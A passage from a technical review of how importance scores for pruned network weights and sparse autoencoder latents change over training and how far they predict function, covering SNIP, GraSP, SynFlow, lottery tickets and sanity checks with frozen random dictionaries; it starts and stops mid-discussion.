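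For a latent with a direction of length 1, the corresponding score is its average activation when it fires. If the activations in the example are constant, the rare latent scores 5 and the common one scores 1, so the order reverses. This average is hard to estimate for rare latents. A latent that fires on average once per million tokens has about a 74% chance of never firing in a sample of 300,000 tokens, which leaves it without a score. If it fires once in the sample, its score depends on a single token, which may be noise. Ignoring the firing rate is therefore fair to rare latents only when the reference data contain enough inputs that activate them.

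## How importance scores change over training

Le Cun and colleagues designed Optimal Brain Damage for networks that had finished training, and many later importance scores also assume a trained network. Resampling requires earlier scores because it overwrites latents while the dictionary is still training. Pruning researchers have computed scores at every stage of training, including before the first step, so their results show how reliable early scores are.

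An importance ranking can settle early in training and still be wrong. Further training may hardly change which parts fall below the cut-off, even though removing those parts would noticeably harm the finished network.

### Scoring before the first training step

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, score the connections of a network whose weights still have their random starting values. They put a gate $c_j$ on each connection, as Mozer and Smolensky had done for units, and take the slope of the loss $L$ at the open gate:

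$$s_j = \frac{|g_j|}{\sum_k |g_k|}, \qquad g_j = \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_j}\right|_{c=1} = w_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}$$

Lee and colleagues score all the connections in an untrained network with a single batch of data, prune once, and then train what is left. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the batch held 128 images. Dividing each score by the sum of all scores does not affect the ranking. They take the absolute value of each connection's effect on the loss because the loss of an untrained network means little. They keep connections that strongly affect the loss in either direction, on the assumption that training can make use of them.

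Wang, Zhang and Grosse (2020), in *Picking Winning Tickets Before Training by Preserving Gradient Flow*, doubted that assumption. An untrained network does no better than chance, so they saw little reason to preserve its loss and tried to preserve its ability to learn instead. A small training step lowers the loss roughly in proportion to the squared length of the gradient $\mathbf{g}$. Their score, GraSP, estimates how removing a weight would change that length, up to a constant factor:

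$$S_j = -\,w_j\,(H\mathbf{g})_j$$

$H$ is again the Hessian. A positive score means removing the weight would increase the gradient's norm, so GraSP removes the weights with the highest scores, not the lowest.

Wang and colleagues also noticed that SNIP tended to empty almost an entire layer when it removed 99% of the weights. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) explained why in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*. They proved that when each weight's score is the weight multiplied by a slope, the scores in every layer of a simple fully connected network without offsets add up to the same total. If that total is 1, the average score is 0.001 in a layer of 1,000 weights and 0.00001 in a layer of 100,000. A single cut-off for the whole network will therefore empty the larger layer first, and a network with an empty layer cannot learn. SNIP and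 GraSP scores follow the same pattern closely enough to cause the problem.

SynFlow, the method Tanaka and colleagues proposed, uses no data. It replaces every weight with its absolute value, feeds in a vector of ones and adds up the outputs:

$$R = \mathbf{1}^{\top}\Big(\prod_{l} |W^{[l]}|\Big)\mathbf{1}, \qquad S_j = \frac{\partial R}{\partial w_j}\,w_j$$

SynFlow scores a weight by summing over all the paths from input to output that pass through it, where each path contributes the product of its absolute weights. For example, suppose a hidden unit in a two-layer network has incoming weights of 0.5 and 0.3 and outgoing weights of 1 and 2. The incoming weights score 1.5 and 0.9, the outgoing weights score 0.8 and 1.6, and both pairs sum to 2.4. SynFlow removes weights over 100 rounds and recomputes the scores each time. As a large layer shrinks, its surviving weights each get a larger share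 of the fixed total, which protects the layer from being emptied.

*Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) compared these scores with magnitude pruning after training. The table shows the largest share of weights each method could remove from two image networks without reducing accuracy.

| Network | Random, before training | SynFlow | SNIP | Magnitude, after training |
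|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 20% | 59% | 59% | 93.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 20% | 79% | 89.3% | 96.5% |

On two other networks, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, pruning by any early score could remove no more weights than random pruning before accuracy fell. Pruning by magnitude after training kept full accuracy with up to 73.8% of weights removed on ResNet-20 and 67.2% on ResNet-50. No early score was best in every setting.

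The early scores beat random pruning mainly because they determine how much to remove from each layer. Accuracy held up when Frankle and colleagues shuffled which weights were removed within each layer. A weight's size before training contains even less information, because it depends only on how widely the layer's random starting values are spread. When every layer had the same spread, magnitude pruning did no better than random pruning. Keeping the weights that GraSP ranked as least important gave the same accuracy as keeping those it ranked as most important.

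### How long the scores take to become useful

These failures could come from the scores themselves or from computing them too early. To find out which, Frankle and colleagues trained networks for some number of steps, pruned them, and then ran the whole training schedule again, so that every network had enough training after pruning no matter when it was pruned. As a control, they also pruned networks at random, which gave the same accuracy at every pruning step.

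Magnitude, SNIP and SynFlow all worked better the later in training they were applied, and their accuracy began to depend on which individual weights they removed. GraSP did not improve in the same way. The pruned networks still fell short of the full network's accuracy unless pruning came nearly halfway through training, and some never reached it. The experiment used one pruning level per network, the highest at which magnitude pruning after training does not reduce accuracy, so earlier pruning might work if fewer weights are removed.

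Importance scores change partly because the relative size of weights in different layers shifts during training. Tanaka and colleagues showed that under gradient descent with very small steps, the sum of squared weights grows at the same rate in every layer of a simple fully connected network. The differences between the layers' sums stay fixed as the sums grow, so the sums become more similar in relative terms. In VGG-19, a larger relative of VGG-16, each layer's average squared weight initially depended on the random initialisation but became roughly inversely proportional to the layer's size after training. A weight's rank by magnitude across the network can therefore change because of its layer's size, regardless of the weight's own function.

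### Lottery tickets and rewinding

Good subnetworks exist early in training, even though the scores available then fail to find them. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin found evidence of such subnetworks in 2019, when they proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis. They trained a network to the end, kept only the largest weights, reset those to their original random values, and trained them again. The resulting subnetwork, which they called a winning ticket, could match the full network.

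On larger networks, resetting the weights to their starting values lost accuracy, but resetting them to their values from slightly later in training, known as rewinding, restored it. Frankle, Dziugaite, Roy and Carbin offered an explanation in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020). They trained two copies of a subnetwork from the same weights, showed them the data in different random orders, and measured the error along the straight line between the two sets of trained weights. If error stayed low along the line, the order of the data had not led the copies to different solutions. Subnetworks of large networks failed this test at initialisation but passed it when rewound to slightly later in training, and they reached full accuracy only when they passed.

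Frankle and colleagues chose pruning masks after training and applied them to weights rewound to step 1,000 for ResNet-20, 2,000 for VGG-16 and 1,000 for ResNet-18. Pruning by magnitude during training did not reach the same accuracy until steps 25,000, 26,000 and 36,000, respectively. Because the masks relied on information from later in training, the rewound networks show that a good selection was possible at these early steps, but not that a score could have identified it then.

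Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, found another difference between resetting and rewinding. They chose masks using images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained the resulting subnetworks on the real CIFAR-10 images. Tickets reset to initialisation did as well with these masks as with masks chosen using real data. For a method that started from partly trained weights, accuracy did depend on the data and on which connections were kept. The final ranking is therefore much more informative about partly trained weights than about their random initial values.

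### Size, speed and acceleration

Lubana and Dick (2020), in *A Gradient Flow Framework For Analyzing Network Pruning*, worked out what the main families of scores measure while a network is still changing. They used gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, in which the weights $\boldsymbol\theta$ change at the rate $-\mathbf{g}$. The squared size of a group of weights then changes as follows:

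$$\frac{d\lVert\boldsymbol\theta\rVert^2}{dt} = -2\,\boldsymbol\theta^{\top}\mathbf{g}, \qquad \frac{d^2\lVert\boldsymbol\theta\rVert^2}{dt^2} = 2\big(\lVert\mathbf{g}\rVert^2 + \boldsymbol\theta^{\top}H\mathbf{g}\big)$$

Magnitude pruning scores parameters by their squared norm, $\lVert\boldsymbol\theta\rVert^2$. Loss-based scores such as SNIP use $|\boldsymbol\theta^{\top}\mathbf{g}|$, which is half the speed at which the squared norm changes during training. GraSP uses $\boldsymbol\theta^{\top}H\mathbf{g}$, which is part of the squared norm's acceleration.

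Magnitude and loss-based scores can rank the same weights in opposite orders. Suppose one weight is 1.0 with a gradient of 0.01, and another is 0.1 with a gradient of −0.5. Magnitude pruning removes the second. Loss-based pruning scores each weight by the absolute value of the weight times its gradient, which gives 0.01 and 0.05, so it removes the first. The second weight is small but growing quickly, and only the loss-based score reflects that growth. At the end of training, both gradients would be near zero, and neither score would reflect the earlier growth.

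Because weights start close to zero, a filter's size is a good measure of how far training has moved it. Lubana and Dick found an average correlation of 0.994 between rankings by size and rankings by distance from the starting values. Early in training, magnitude pruning therefore keeps the filters that have changed the most so far. This makes sense if the slower-changing filters are dispensable, but not if they change slowly because the inputs they learn from are rare.

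Lubana and Dick compared the scores by pruning filters from three image networks over 1, 5 or 25 rounds, with one epoch (a full pass through the training data) before each round. They describe magnitude as consistently better than the loss-based score, and it was ahead in 17 of their 18 comparisons, by up to 1.4 percentage points. The exception was VGG-13 pruned in a single round on the 100-class version of CIFAR, where the loss-based score led by 0.7 points.

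Lubana and Dick found that pruning with GraSP did little harm at the first step of training but could ruin a network a few epochs later. On ResNet-56 with ten classes, accuracy was 90.8% with one round of pruning, 80.2% with five and 10.0% with 25, which is no better than guessing. GraSP prunes the filters whose removal lengthens the gradient most, and these are often the ones whose removal raises the loss most. After a few epochs many of them are in the early layers, and the network cannot recover once those layers are gone. Lubana and Dick corrected this by taking the absolute value of the score, which favours removals that leave the gradient's length unchanged. Accuracy was then 91.2% with one round, 91.3% with five and 91.6% with 25.

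### Early-bird tickets and a stable mask

You and colleagues looked for a way to detect during training that a ranking had settled. Their method, early-bird tickets, scores each filter by the scale parameter that the following normalisation layer applies to it. After every epoch they mark the lowest-scoring filters for removal and compare the marks with those from the previous epoch. For $n$ filters with mask $\mathbf{m}^{(t)}$ after epoch $t$, the share of marks that changed is

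$$d_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|m_i^{(t)} - m_i^{(t-1)}\big|$$

You et al. stop training and prune once this mask distance has stayed low for a set number of epochs. According to Frankle et al., this happens at around epoch 20, compared with epoch 1 or 2 for rewinding. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because You et al. remove whole filters and lottery-ticket pruning removes single weights.

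Lubana and Dick give a reason to wait until the magnitude ranking stops changing before pruning. A filter that stays marked for pruning has a small scale parameter that is also changing little. The product of the parameter and its change approximates the loss-based score, so pruning by a stable magnitude ranking also tends to preserve the loss. On three networks, this product correlated more strongly with the loss-based score as the mask distance fell. They also report that networks pruned after this minimal training finish close to the accuracy of the originals.

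A low mask distance can be misleading. Suppose that 20 of 100 filters are marked, and that in each epoch one filter loses its mark and another gains one. The mask distance between consecutive epochs is only 0.02, yet the whole marked set could change in 20 epochs. Comparing masks several epochs apart would reveal this drift. But no comparison of masks can detect a part that is wrongly marked throughout because it stays below the cut-off, having barely started to learn.

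### Revising the selection throughout training

Dynamic sparse training avoids having to choose a single moment to prune. The network starts with only a fraction of its possible connections, and at regular intervals the method drops the smallest weights and adds the same number of new ones. Sparse Evolutionary Training (SET), which Mocanu and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds new connections at random. RigL, from Evci and colleagues, adds them where the gradient of the loss with respect to the missing weight is largest in magnitude. This gradient can be computed even though the weight is zero, so RigL can estimate which missing connections would help most.

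Wang and colleagues note that methods that revise their connections during training generally reach higher accuracy than networks with a fixed set of sparse connections. This suggests that the early selection contained mistakes worth correcting. But Frankle and colleagues report that Evci and colleagues had to train for five times the usual period to match pruning after training.

Resampling latents is similar to pruning and regrowing connections, and both depend on the interval between rounds. A new connection starts out small, so the next round will remove it unless it has had time to grow. The time a new latent needs depends on how often its feature appears.

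### Rare features learn more slowly

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, calculated how this affects the decoder. Take a single feature that is active with probability $p$, and assume that the latent already fires at the right times. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the error in its decoder direction shrinks as

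$$\text{error}(t) = \text{error}(0)\,e^{-\eta p t}$$

A feature contributes to the average gradient only on the inputs where it is active, so halving its activation frequency $p$ doubles the time needed to reduce its error by a given fraction. Bricken and colleagues reported frequencies ranging from one token in a thousand to one in a million. By the time the error for a feature at the common end of that range has fallen by 99%, the error for one at the rare end has fallen by less than 0.5%.

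Many dictionaries train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients. This only narrows the gap. Vafaii and colleagues show that, under simplified conditions, the fastest-learning feature still learns faster than the slowest by at least the square root of the ratio between the highest and lowest firing rates. For the two features above, that is a factor of about 32, and the error for the rare one would have fallen by about 14%. Real latents also have to learn when to fire, which the calculation takes as given.

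A ranking of latents by importance could therefore settle early simply because common latents learn quickly and take the top places while rare ones stay near the bottom. The mask distance would then be small even if the early ranking were unreliable. A fair test would compute mask distance separately for groups of latents with similar firing rates, and check whether latents marked unimportant early in training were still unimportant at the end.

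### Recovery curves on data with known features

Researchers know the true features in artificial data, so they can check which ones a dictionary has found. Vafaii and colleagues used SynthSAEBench with 16,384 features, whose firing rates ranged from 0.0005 to 0.4. Their dictionaries had one latent per feature. They measured detection by F1, which accounts for both missed activations and false alarms and equals 1 when there are none. The table gives averages over three seeds (random starting points) after about 200 million training samples.

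| Dictionary | F1, all features | F1, rarest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.326 | 0.187 |
| BatchTopK | 0.445 | 0.298 |
| Matryoshka | 0.546 | 0.405 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.641 | 0.524 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.783 | 0.824 |
| BeFOND | 0.970 | 0.952 |

JumpReLU learns a firing threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. Matching pursuit picks latents one at a time to explain what remains of the input. BeFOND, Vafaii and colleagues' own method, replaces the encoder with repeated inference, and its decoder updates compensate for differences in firing rate.

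The first four dictionaries are worse at detecting rare features than features in general. A shortage of examples cannot be the whole explanation, because even the rarest feature appears in about 100,000 of the 200 million samples. Matching pursuit and BeFOND also show that low recovery of rare features is avoidable. But BeFOND takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK, and its results come from recipes its developers tuned.

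Vafaii and colleagues also measured recovery during training. In a comparison of learning rules, after 1,000 updates (about two million samples), BeFOND's directions had an alignment score of 0.500 with the true ones, and its F1 for the rarest quarter of features was 0.280. Two versions with ordinary gradient updates for the decoder remained below both scores after 100,000 updates. Full BeFOND runs with other settings ended at 0.898 for alignment and 0.952 for rare-feature F1. At 1,000 updates, alignment was therefore more than half its final level, while rare-feature F1 was less than a third. This comparison is rough because the settings and the two measures differ.

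The full recovery curves cover one seed per method, and those for the standard dictionaries join points from separate runs. Each curve describes the dictionary as a whole at each stage, so a rising curve could mean that existing latents improved or that different latents replaced them. Distinguishing the two would require tracking individual latents within one run.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how unequal firing rates affect which features a dictionary has recovered by the end of training. They generated data from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each dictionary 3,200 latents. When all the features were equally common, a TopK dictionary recovered 99.9% of them. When firing rates ranged from about three in a million to six in a hundred, it recovered 43%, almost all of them among the most frequent. BatchTopK,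 JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries recovered 7–9% at these unequal rates. They also did poorly at equal rates, where BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 features, so rarity alone does not explain their poor recovery.

All four dictionaries explained about 71% of the variance in the data with unequal rates, although one had found roughly five times as many features as the others. Reconstruction is therefore a poor signal of when learning is complete. Korznikov and colleagues observed on real language models that the loss levels off early, while decoder directions are still close to their random starting points.

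Scores on tests of common concepts may also level off before the dictionary has seen enough examples of rare features to learn them. Vafaii and colleagues trained a BeFOND dictionary with 524,288 latents on activations from Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model. After about 6 million tokens, its single latents detected concepts across 113 classification tasks as well as single latents from a published dictionary trained on 8 billion tokens. A feature that occurs once per million tokens would have appeared about six times by then.

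### Dictionaries that differ only in their seed

Which latents a dictionary ends up with depends on the random seed as well as the data. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that dictionaries trained on identical data with different seeds shared only about 30% of their latents, as Noël (2026) reports in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*. TopK dictionaries depended on the seed more than ReLU ones did.

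An importance score computed within one run cannot show whether a latent has a counterpart in a dictionary trained from another seed, even if the latent ranks highly from an early checkpoint to the last. A latent with no counterpart may still be meaningful, since each run may have found a different part of a larger set of real features. A low score is equally hard to interpret, because a feature that one dictionary represents with a weak latent may have a strong one in another. For someone who needs a particular feature, training several dictionaries and searching all of them may be safer than trusting the ranking in one.

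To remove variation due to initialization, Noël trained six TopK dictionaries from the same initial weights, so each latent started with the same direction in all six. The dictionaries differed in one training choice, such as a lower learning rate, a stricter limit on active latents or a different order of the data. Noël then ablated latents and measured how much the language model's predictions changed at the same tokens for all six. A reliability coefficient estimates the squared correlation between such measurements on different sets of dictionaries. It was 0.87 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.77 for Gemma-3-1B, a smaller and newer model.

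When dictionaries shared a starting point, the measured importance of these latents was fairly robust to how training proceeded. The estimates come from 93 latents in the first model and 53 in the second, all of which fired on a shared set of tokens in every dictionary. The comparison excludes latents that died under any of the six training choices, and an early decision matters most for those latents.

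## Where pruning scores failed to predict function

An importance score can stay stable throughout training and still be a poor guide to what a unit does. Several groups of pruning researchers have checked whether the parts scored as important matter, and often found that they did not. Similar checks on dictionaries raise doubts about the tests researchers use to judge them.

### Selective units and the damage from removing them

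People who study networks often look for units that respond to one recognisable thing, on the assumption that such units do important work. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this assumption on three image classifiers. For each unit they measured the average activation on each class of image and computed a selectivity index:

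$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the average for the class that activates the unit most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the average over all other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5.

They then set each unit's activation to zero and recorded the loss on test images. In a small network for handwritten digits, the Spearman correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in loss was only 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units had little effect. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed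 none. On ImageNet, removing selective units was also no more harmful than removing others.

The sum of a filter's absolute weights, a common pruning score, does predict the damage from removing the filter. Morcos and colleagues found that this sum was largely unrelated to selectivity, so pruning by it depends little on how selectively a filter responds.

Averaging the loss over all classes explains part of this result, because it makes units that matter for only one class look less important. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed single units from a digit classifier with 30 hidden units and 94.6% accuracy. Removing a unit that mattered mainly for the digit 1 lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 percentage points. Removing one that mattered for several digits lowered it by 44.5 points, and accuracy on 1, 4, 7 and 9 fell by more than 80 points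 each. Even so, the selective unit may be the better guide to whether the input is a 1.

Removing units one at a time can also hide the importance of selective units that duplicate one another. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports that a 2018 study confirmed the result when removing single units but found selectivity beneficial when removing many together. Meyes and colleagues found that removing two units together did more damage than the two separate removals combined.

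Leavitt and Morcos avoided this problem by penalising class selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarises their results, which showed that networks do not need class-selective units and that such units sometimes impair them. But *Selectivity considered harmful* cites a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing units highly selective for edge orientation did more harm than removing less selective ones. The result for class selectivity may not apply to latents, because they usually respond to properties narrower than a class.

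### Shuffling the selection

Suppose pruning by a score leaves 40% of the weights in one layer and 5% in the next. To test whether the score identified the right weights, researchers can keep the same percentages but choose the weights within each layer at random. If the network trains to the same accuracy, the score was useful only for setting the percentages.

Su and colleagues took SNIP, GraSP and lottery tickets reset to their initial weights, and shuffled which weights were kept within each layer. This did not lower accuracy. The same methods had already done as well with scrambled images and random labels as with real data.

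Su and colleagues then did without scores altogether. They had noticed that existing methods keep a smaller share of the weights in deeper layers, so they wrote a simple formula with the same trend. In a ResNet with $L$ layers, the share of weights that layer $l$ keeps is proportional to

$$(L - l + 1)^2 + (L - l + 1)$$

With 32 layers, layer 16 keeps a share of its weights about 0.29 times as large as layer 1's. For VGG networks, the formula was divided by $l^2$, which makes the share fall faster. The weights to keep within each layer were chosen at random, and the resulting networks were called random tickets. The table shows test accuracy with 98% of the weights removed. Tiny-ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

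| Method | ResNet32, CIFAR-10 | VGG19, CIFAR-10 | ResNet32, Tiny-ImageNet | VGG19, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery ticket, reset | 88.9% | 10.0% | not given | not given |
| SNIP | 87.9% | 81.4% | 32.1% | 9.4% |
| GraSP | 89.2% | 91.9% | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Random ticket | 89.1% | 92.5% | 43.9% | 55.9% |

Some methods score very low on VGG19 because they leave almost no weights in certain layers. The formula prevents this. On ResNet32 with CIFAR-10, all four methods were within 0.4 points of one another with 90% of the weights removed. Su and colleagues had tried only a few decreasing formulas and did not tune them carefully.

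Frankle and colleagues also found that shuffling did not reduce the accuracy of networks pruned before training. Giving the remaining weights new random starting values made no difference to accuracy either.

With very few weights left, shuffling SynFlow's selection even improved it on two networks. SynFlow tends to remove whole neurons, because removing one of a neuron's weights lowers the scores of the neuron's other weights and makes SynFlow more likely to remove them in the next round. On ResNet-18 it removed 69% of the neurons, compared with 32% for SNIP and 14% for GraSP. Shuffling reduced SynFlow's figure to 3.5%.

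When Frankle and colleagues reversed the rankings and removed the highest-scoring weights, accuracy fell for magnitude, SNIP and SynFlow. This drop does not show that the highest-scoring weights within a layer were the right ones to keep, because reversing a ranking of the whole network also changes how many weights each layer keeps.

### Training the pruned network from scratch

In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018), Liu, Sun and colleagues replaced the weights that pruning had kept with new random ones and trained the pruned networks from the beginning. They trained some for as many epochs as the original network and others for longer, because a smaller network needs more epochs to use about the same total computation.

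One of the methods scores each filter by the sum of its absolute weights and removes a fixed percentage of filters from each layer, lowest scores first. The pruned network has the same shape whichever filters are removed, so training that shape from scratch doesn't use the scores. Two pruned versions of ResNet-34 reached 72.56% and 72.29% accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning. Networks of the same shapes trained from scratch with the larger training budget reached 73.03% and 72.91%.

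Another method, Network Slimming, ranks filters across the whole network, which determines how many each layer keeps. Training the pruned network from scratch with the larger budget beat fine-tuning in eight of ten CIFAR comparisons. On ImageNet, it reached 71.18% accuracy, compared with 68.62% for fine-tuning.

The ranking was still useful for choosing the network's shape. On a VGG network, the shapes that Network Slimming found matched the accuracy of uniformly pruned networks with a fifth as many parameters. When it removed 60% of the filters from VGG-16, it kept all 128 filters in the fourth layer but only about 48 of 512 in the eleventh. Liu and colleagues reused such proportions on a larger VGG network and a different dataset, where they worked much better than uniform pruning. But on a ResNet, Network Slimming removed similar shares throughout the network, and its shapes were not clearly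 better than uniform ones. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they pruned individual weights from another ResNet and a DenseNet.

Pruning single weights gave different results. With 60% of ResNet-50's weights removed, fine-tuning reached 76.09% accuracy on ImageNet, while training from scratch reached 74.91% even with the larger training budget.

Later work disputed the result for whole filters. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) reported that fine-tuning beats training from scratch with a suitable schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned briefly at a low learning rate, as was usual. In *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023) examined how much this choice mattered, using ResNet-34 and 100 ImageNet classes.

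When Wang, Qin and colleagues removed 95% of the filters from the layers they pruned, training from scratch reached 76.7% accuracy. A network pruned after 30 epochs and retrained for 90 more reached 77.6% with an initial learning rate of 0.01, and 79.6% with a rate of 0.1. Another 60 epochs at the lower rate closed the gap between those two results, so the lower-rate network had not finished training. When both approaches were given the same total computation, pruning was still better with 10–70% of the filters removed, about equal at 90%, and slightly worse at 95%. Wang, Qin and colleagues note that a better schedule might also improve training from scratch. Cheng and colleagues found in their own comparison that fine-tuning generally did better than training from scratch, by a wide margin on ImageNet.

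Liu and colleagues therefore went too far in concluding that inherited weights are typically not useful. But weights can be worth inheriting even if the score that selected them is poor, because randomly chosen filters also come with trained weights. Judging the score requires comparing it with other ways of choosing filters under the same retraining.

Such comparisons show small differences in accuracy. Wang, Qin and colleagues pruned ResNet-50 using a simple score from 2017, the sum of absolute weights, and retrained it for 90 epochs with a better schedule. The network reached 75.24% on ImageNet with 2.31 times less computation. Four newer methods with speedups between 2.18 and 2.31 had reported accuracies of 74.95% to 75.36%. Wang, Qin and colleagues also cite a study in which even random pruning did about as well as sophisticated methods when it used a good schedule. Retraining can evidently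 recover much of the accuracy lost by choosing poorly what to prune.

### Where the choice of weights does matter

Some methods do depend on the particular weights they keep. Su and colleagues tested learning-rate rewinding, which trains a network fully, removes the smallest weights, and retrains the rest from their trained values with the original learning-rate schedule. With 90% of its weights removed, ResNet32 reached 94.14% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Shuffling the values of the remaining weights within each layer lowered accuracy to 92.38%, and using half of the data in the pruning step lowered it to 93.01%.

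These checks are weaker than the ones SNIP and GraSP failed. Shuffling the values doesn't change which weights are kept, and training on half the data changes both the selection and the inherited values. The results therefore show that the trained values matter, but they don't isolate the effect of choosing which weights to keep.

Frankle and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they shuffled which weights were pruned by magnitude after training, and when they gave rewound lottery tickets new starting values. SNIP and SynFlow also became sensitive to shuffling when applied later in training. The failures therefore came from scoring untrained weights, and the same formulas can be informative once a network has learned something.

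The choice of score also matters for trained language models, especially without retraining, as the earlier results from Sun and colleagues and from Mishra showed. Wanda removes the same share of weights from every layer, so its lead over magnitude pruning on LLaMA-7B did not come from keeping more weights in some layers than in others. The studies that compared shuffled selections or trained from scratch used image classifiers and retrained them, so the remaining weights could compensate for the removed ones.

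### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues applied similar reasoning to sparse autoencoders. If a test can tell whether a dictionary has learned real features, a dictionary that cannot learn properly should fail it. They trained three kinds of restricted dictionary alongside ordinary ones:

- With a **frozen decoder**, every latent keeps a random direction, and training adjusts only the encoder and offsets.
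- With a **frozen encoder**, random weights largely determine when each latent fires, and training adjusts the firing threshold and the decoder.
- With a **soft-frozen decoder**, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

The main experiments used a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, dictionaries of 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens of web text. Korznikov and colleagues measured how much of the activations' variance each dictionary explained and ran three further tests.

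In the interpretability test, a language model writes a description of a latent from passages that activate it. A second model uses the description to predict which of 100 other passages activate the latent. Sparse probing measures how well a classifier can detect a concept from the top-ranked latent alone, or from the top five. In the causal editing test, changing some latents should alter one fact about a subject, such as which country a city is in, but not others, such as the language people speak there.

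The best restricted dictionary scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing, with the best restricted dictionary chosen separately for each test. The table gives the results for BatchTopK dictionaries with about 160 active latents per token, averaged over three seeds.

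| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No restricted dictionary came close to the trained dictionary on every measure. The soft-frozen decoder matched it on editing but was 0.06 behind on probing with one latent. The frozen decoder was close on probing but 0.17 behind on editing. The random directions of the frozen decoder in the table came from a distribution fitted to real activations, so they contained some information about the model.

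Korznikov and colleagues made 30 statistical comparisons for each measure, across two models, three layers and two types of dictionary. Full training was significantly better in all 30 for variance explained, in 21 for probing and in 20 for editing. Training therefore improves these scores, but often only slightly.

The editing score needs careful interpretation because it averages whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. An edit that does nothing fails the first test and passes the second, so it should score about 0.5. One frozen dictionary for Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained dictionary. On that model, and on a later layer of Gemma where every score was between 0.49 and 0.52, the editing score could hardly have distinguished a good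 dictionary from a useless one. It did separate them on Gemma's middle layer, where the frozen decoder scored 0.554, not far above the score for doing nothing.

Probing has a different weakness because it uses the best of more than 70,000 latents, and some will correlate with a concept by chance. The frozen encoder reached 0.638 this way, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The descriptions of its latents were much worse, though, with only about 30% of the latents scoring above 0.7 on interpretability.

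Korznikov and colleagues considered the objection that testing latents one at a time is unfair because several latents may represent a concept together. Probing with five latents widened the gap between trained and restricted dictionaries from 0.03 to 0.05 on the middle layer of Gemma, but the best restricted dictionaries were still within 8% of the trained ones in every setting. They describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluations, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

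*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports a related experiment that randomised the language model instead of the dictionary. Dictionaries trained on Pythia models with random weights often had interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of dictionaries trained on the real models. A random model has learned nothing about language, so a high average score is weak evidence that latents correspond to anything the model learned.

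### The lazy-training hypothesis

Korznikov and colleagues propose, as an unconfirmed hypothesis, that dictionaries may do well on these tests through lazy training, without learning new directions. In lazy training, a network reduces its loss through many small adjustments while its weights stay close to their random starting values. A dictionary with tens of thousands of random directions can approximate many activations if the encoder learns which of them to combine.

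In one study, a JumpReLU dictionary explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, compared with 86% at the end. At the 5% point, most of its directions had barely moved. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* similarly reports that, in runs with limited computation, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries from different seeds is within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries.

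The soft-frozen decoder was meant to test the hypothesis. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that an arbitrary feature direction has a chance below $10^{-315}$ of lying within cosine 0.8 of any of the 73,728 random starts. A soft-frozen latent therefore has practically no chance of pointing exactly along a given feature.

It can still point partly along it. Let $\mathbf{w}$ be a latent's starting direction and $\mathbf{u}$ any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The limit allows the latent to move to

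$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{w} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

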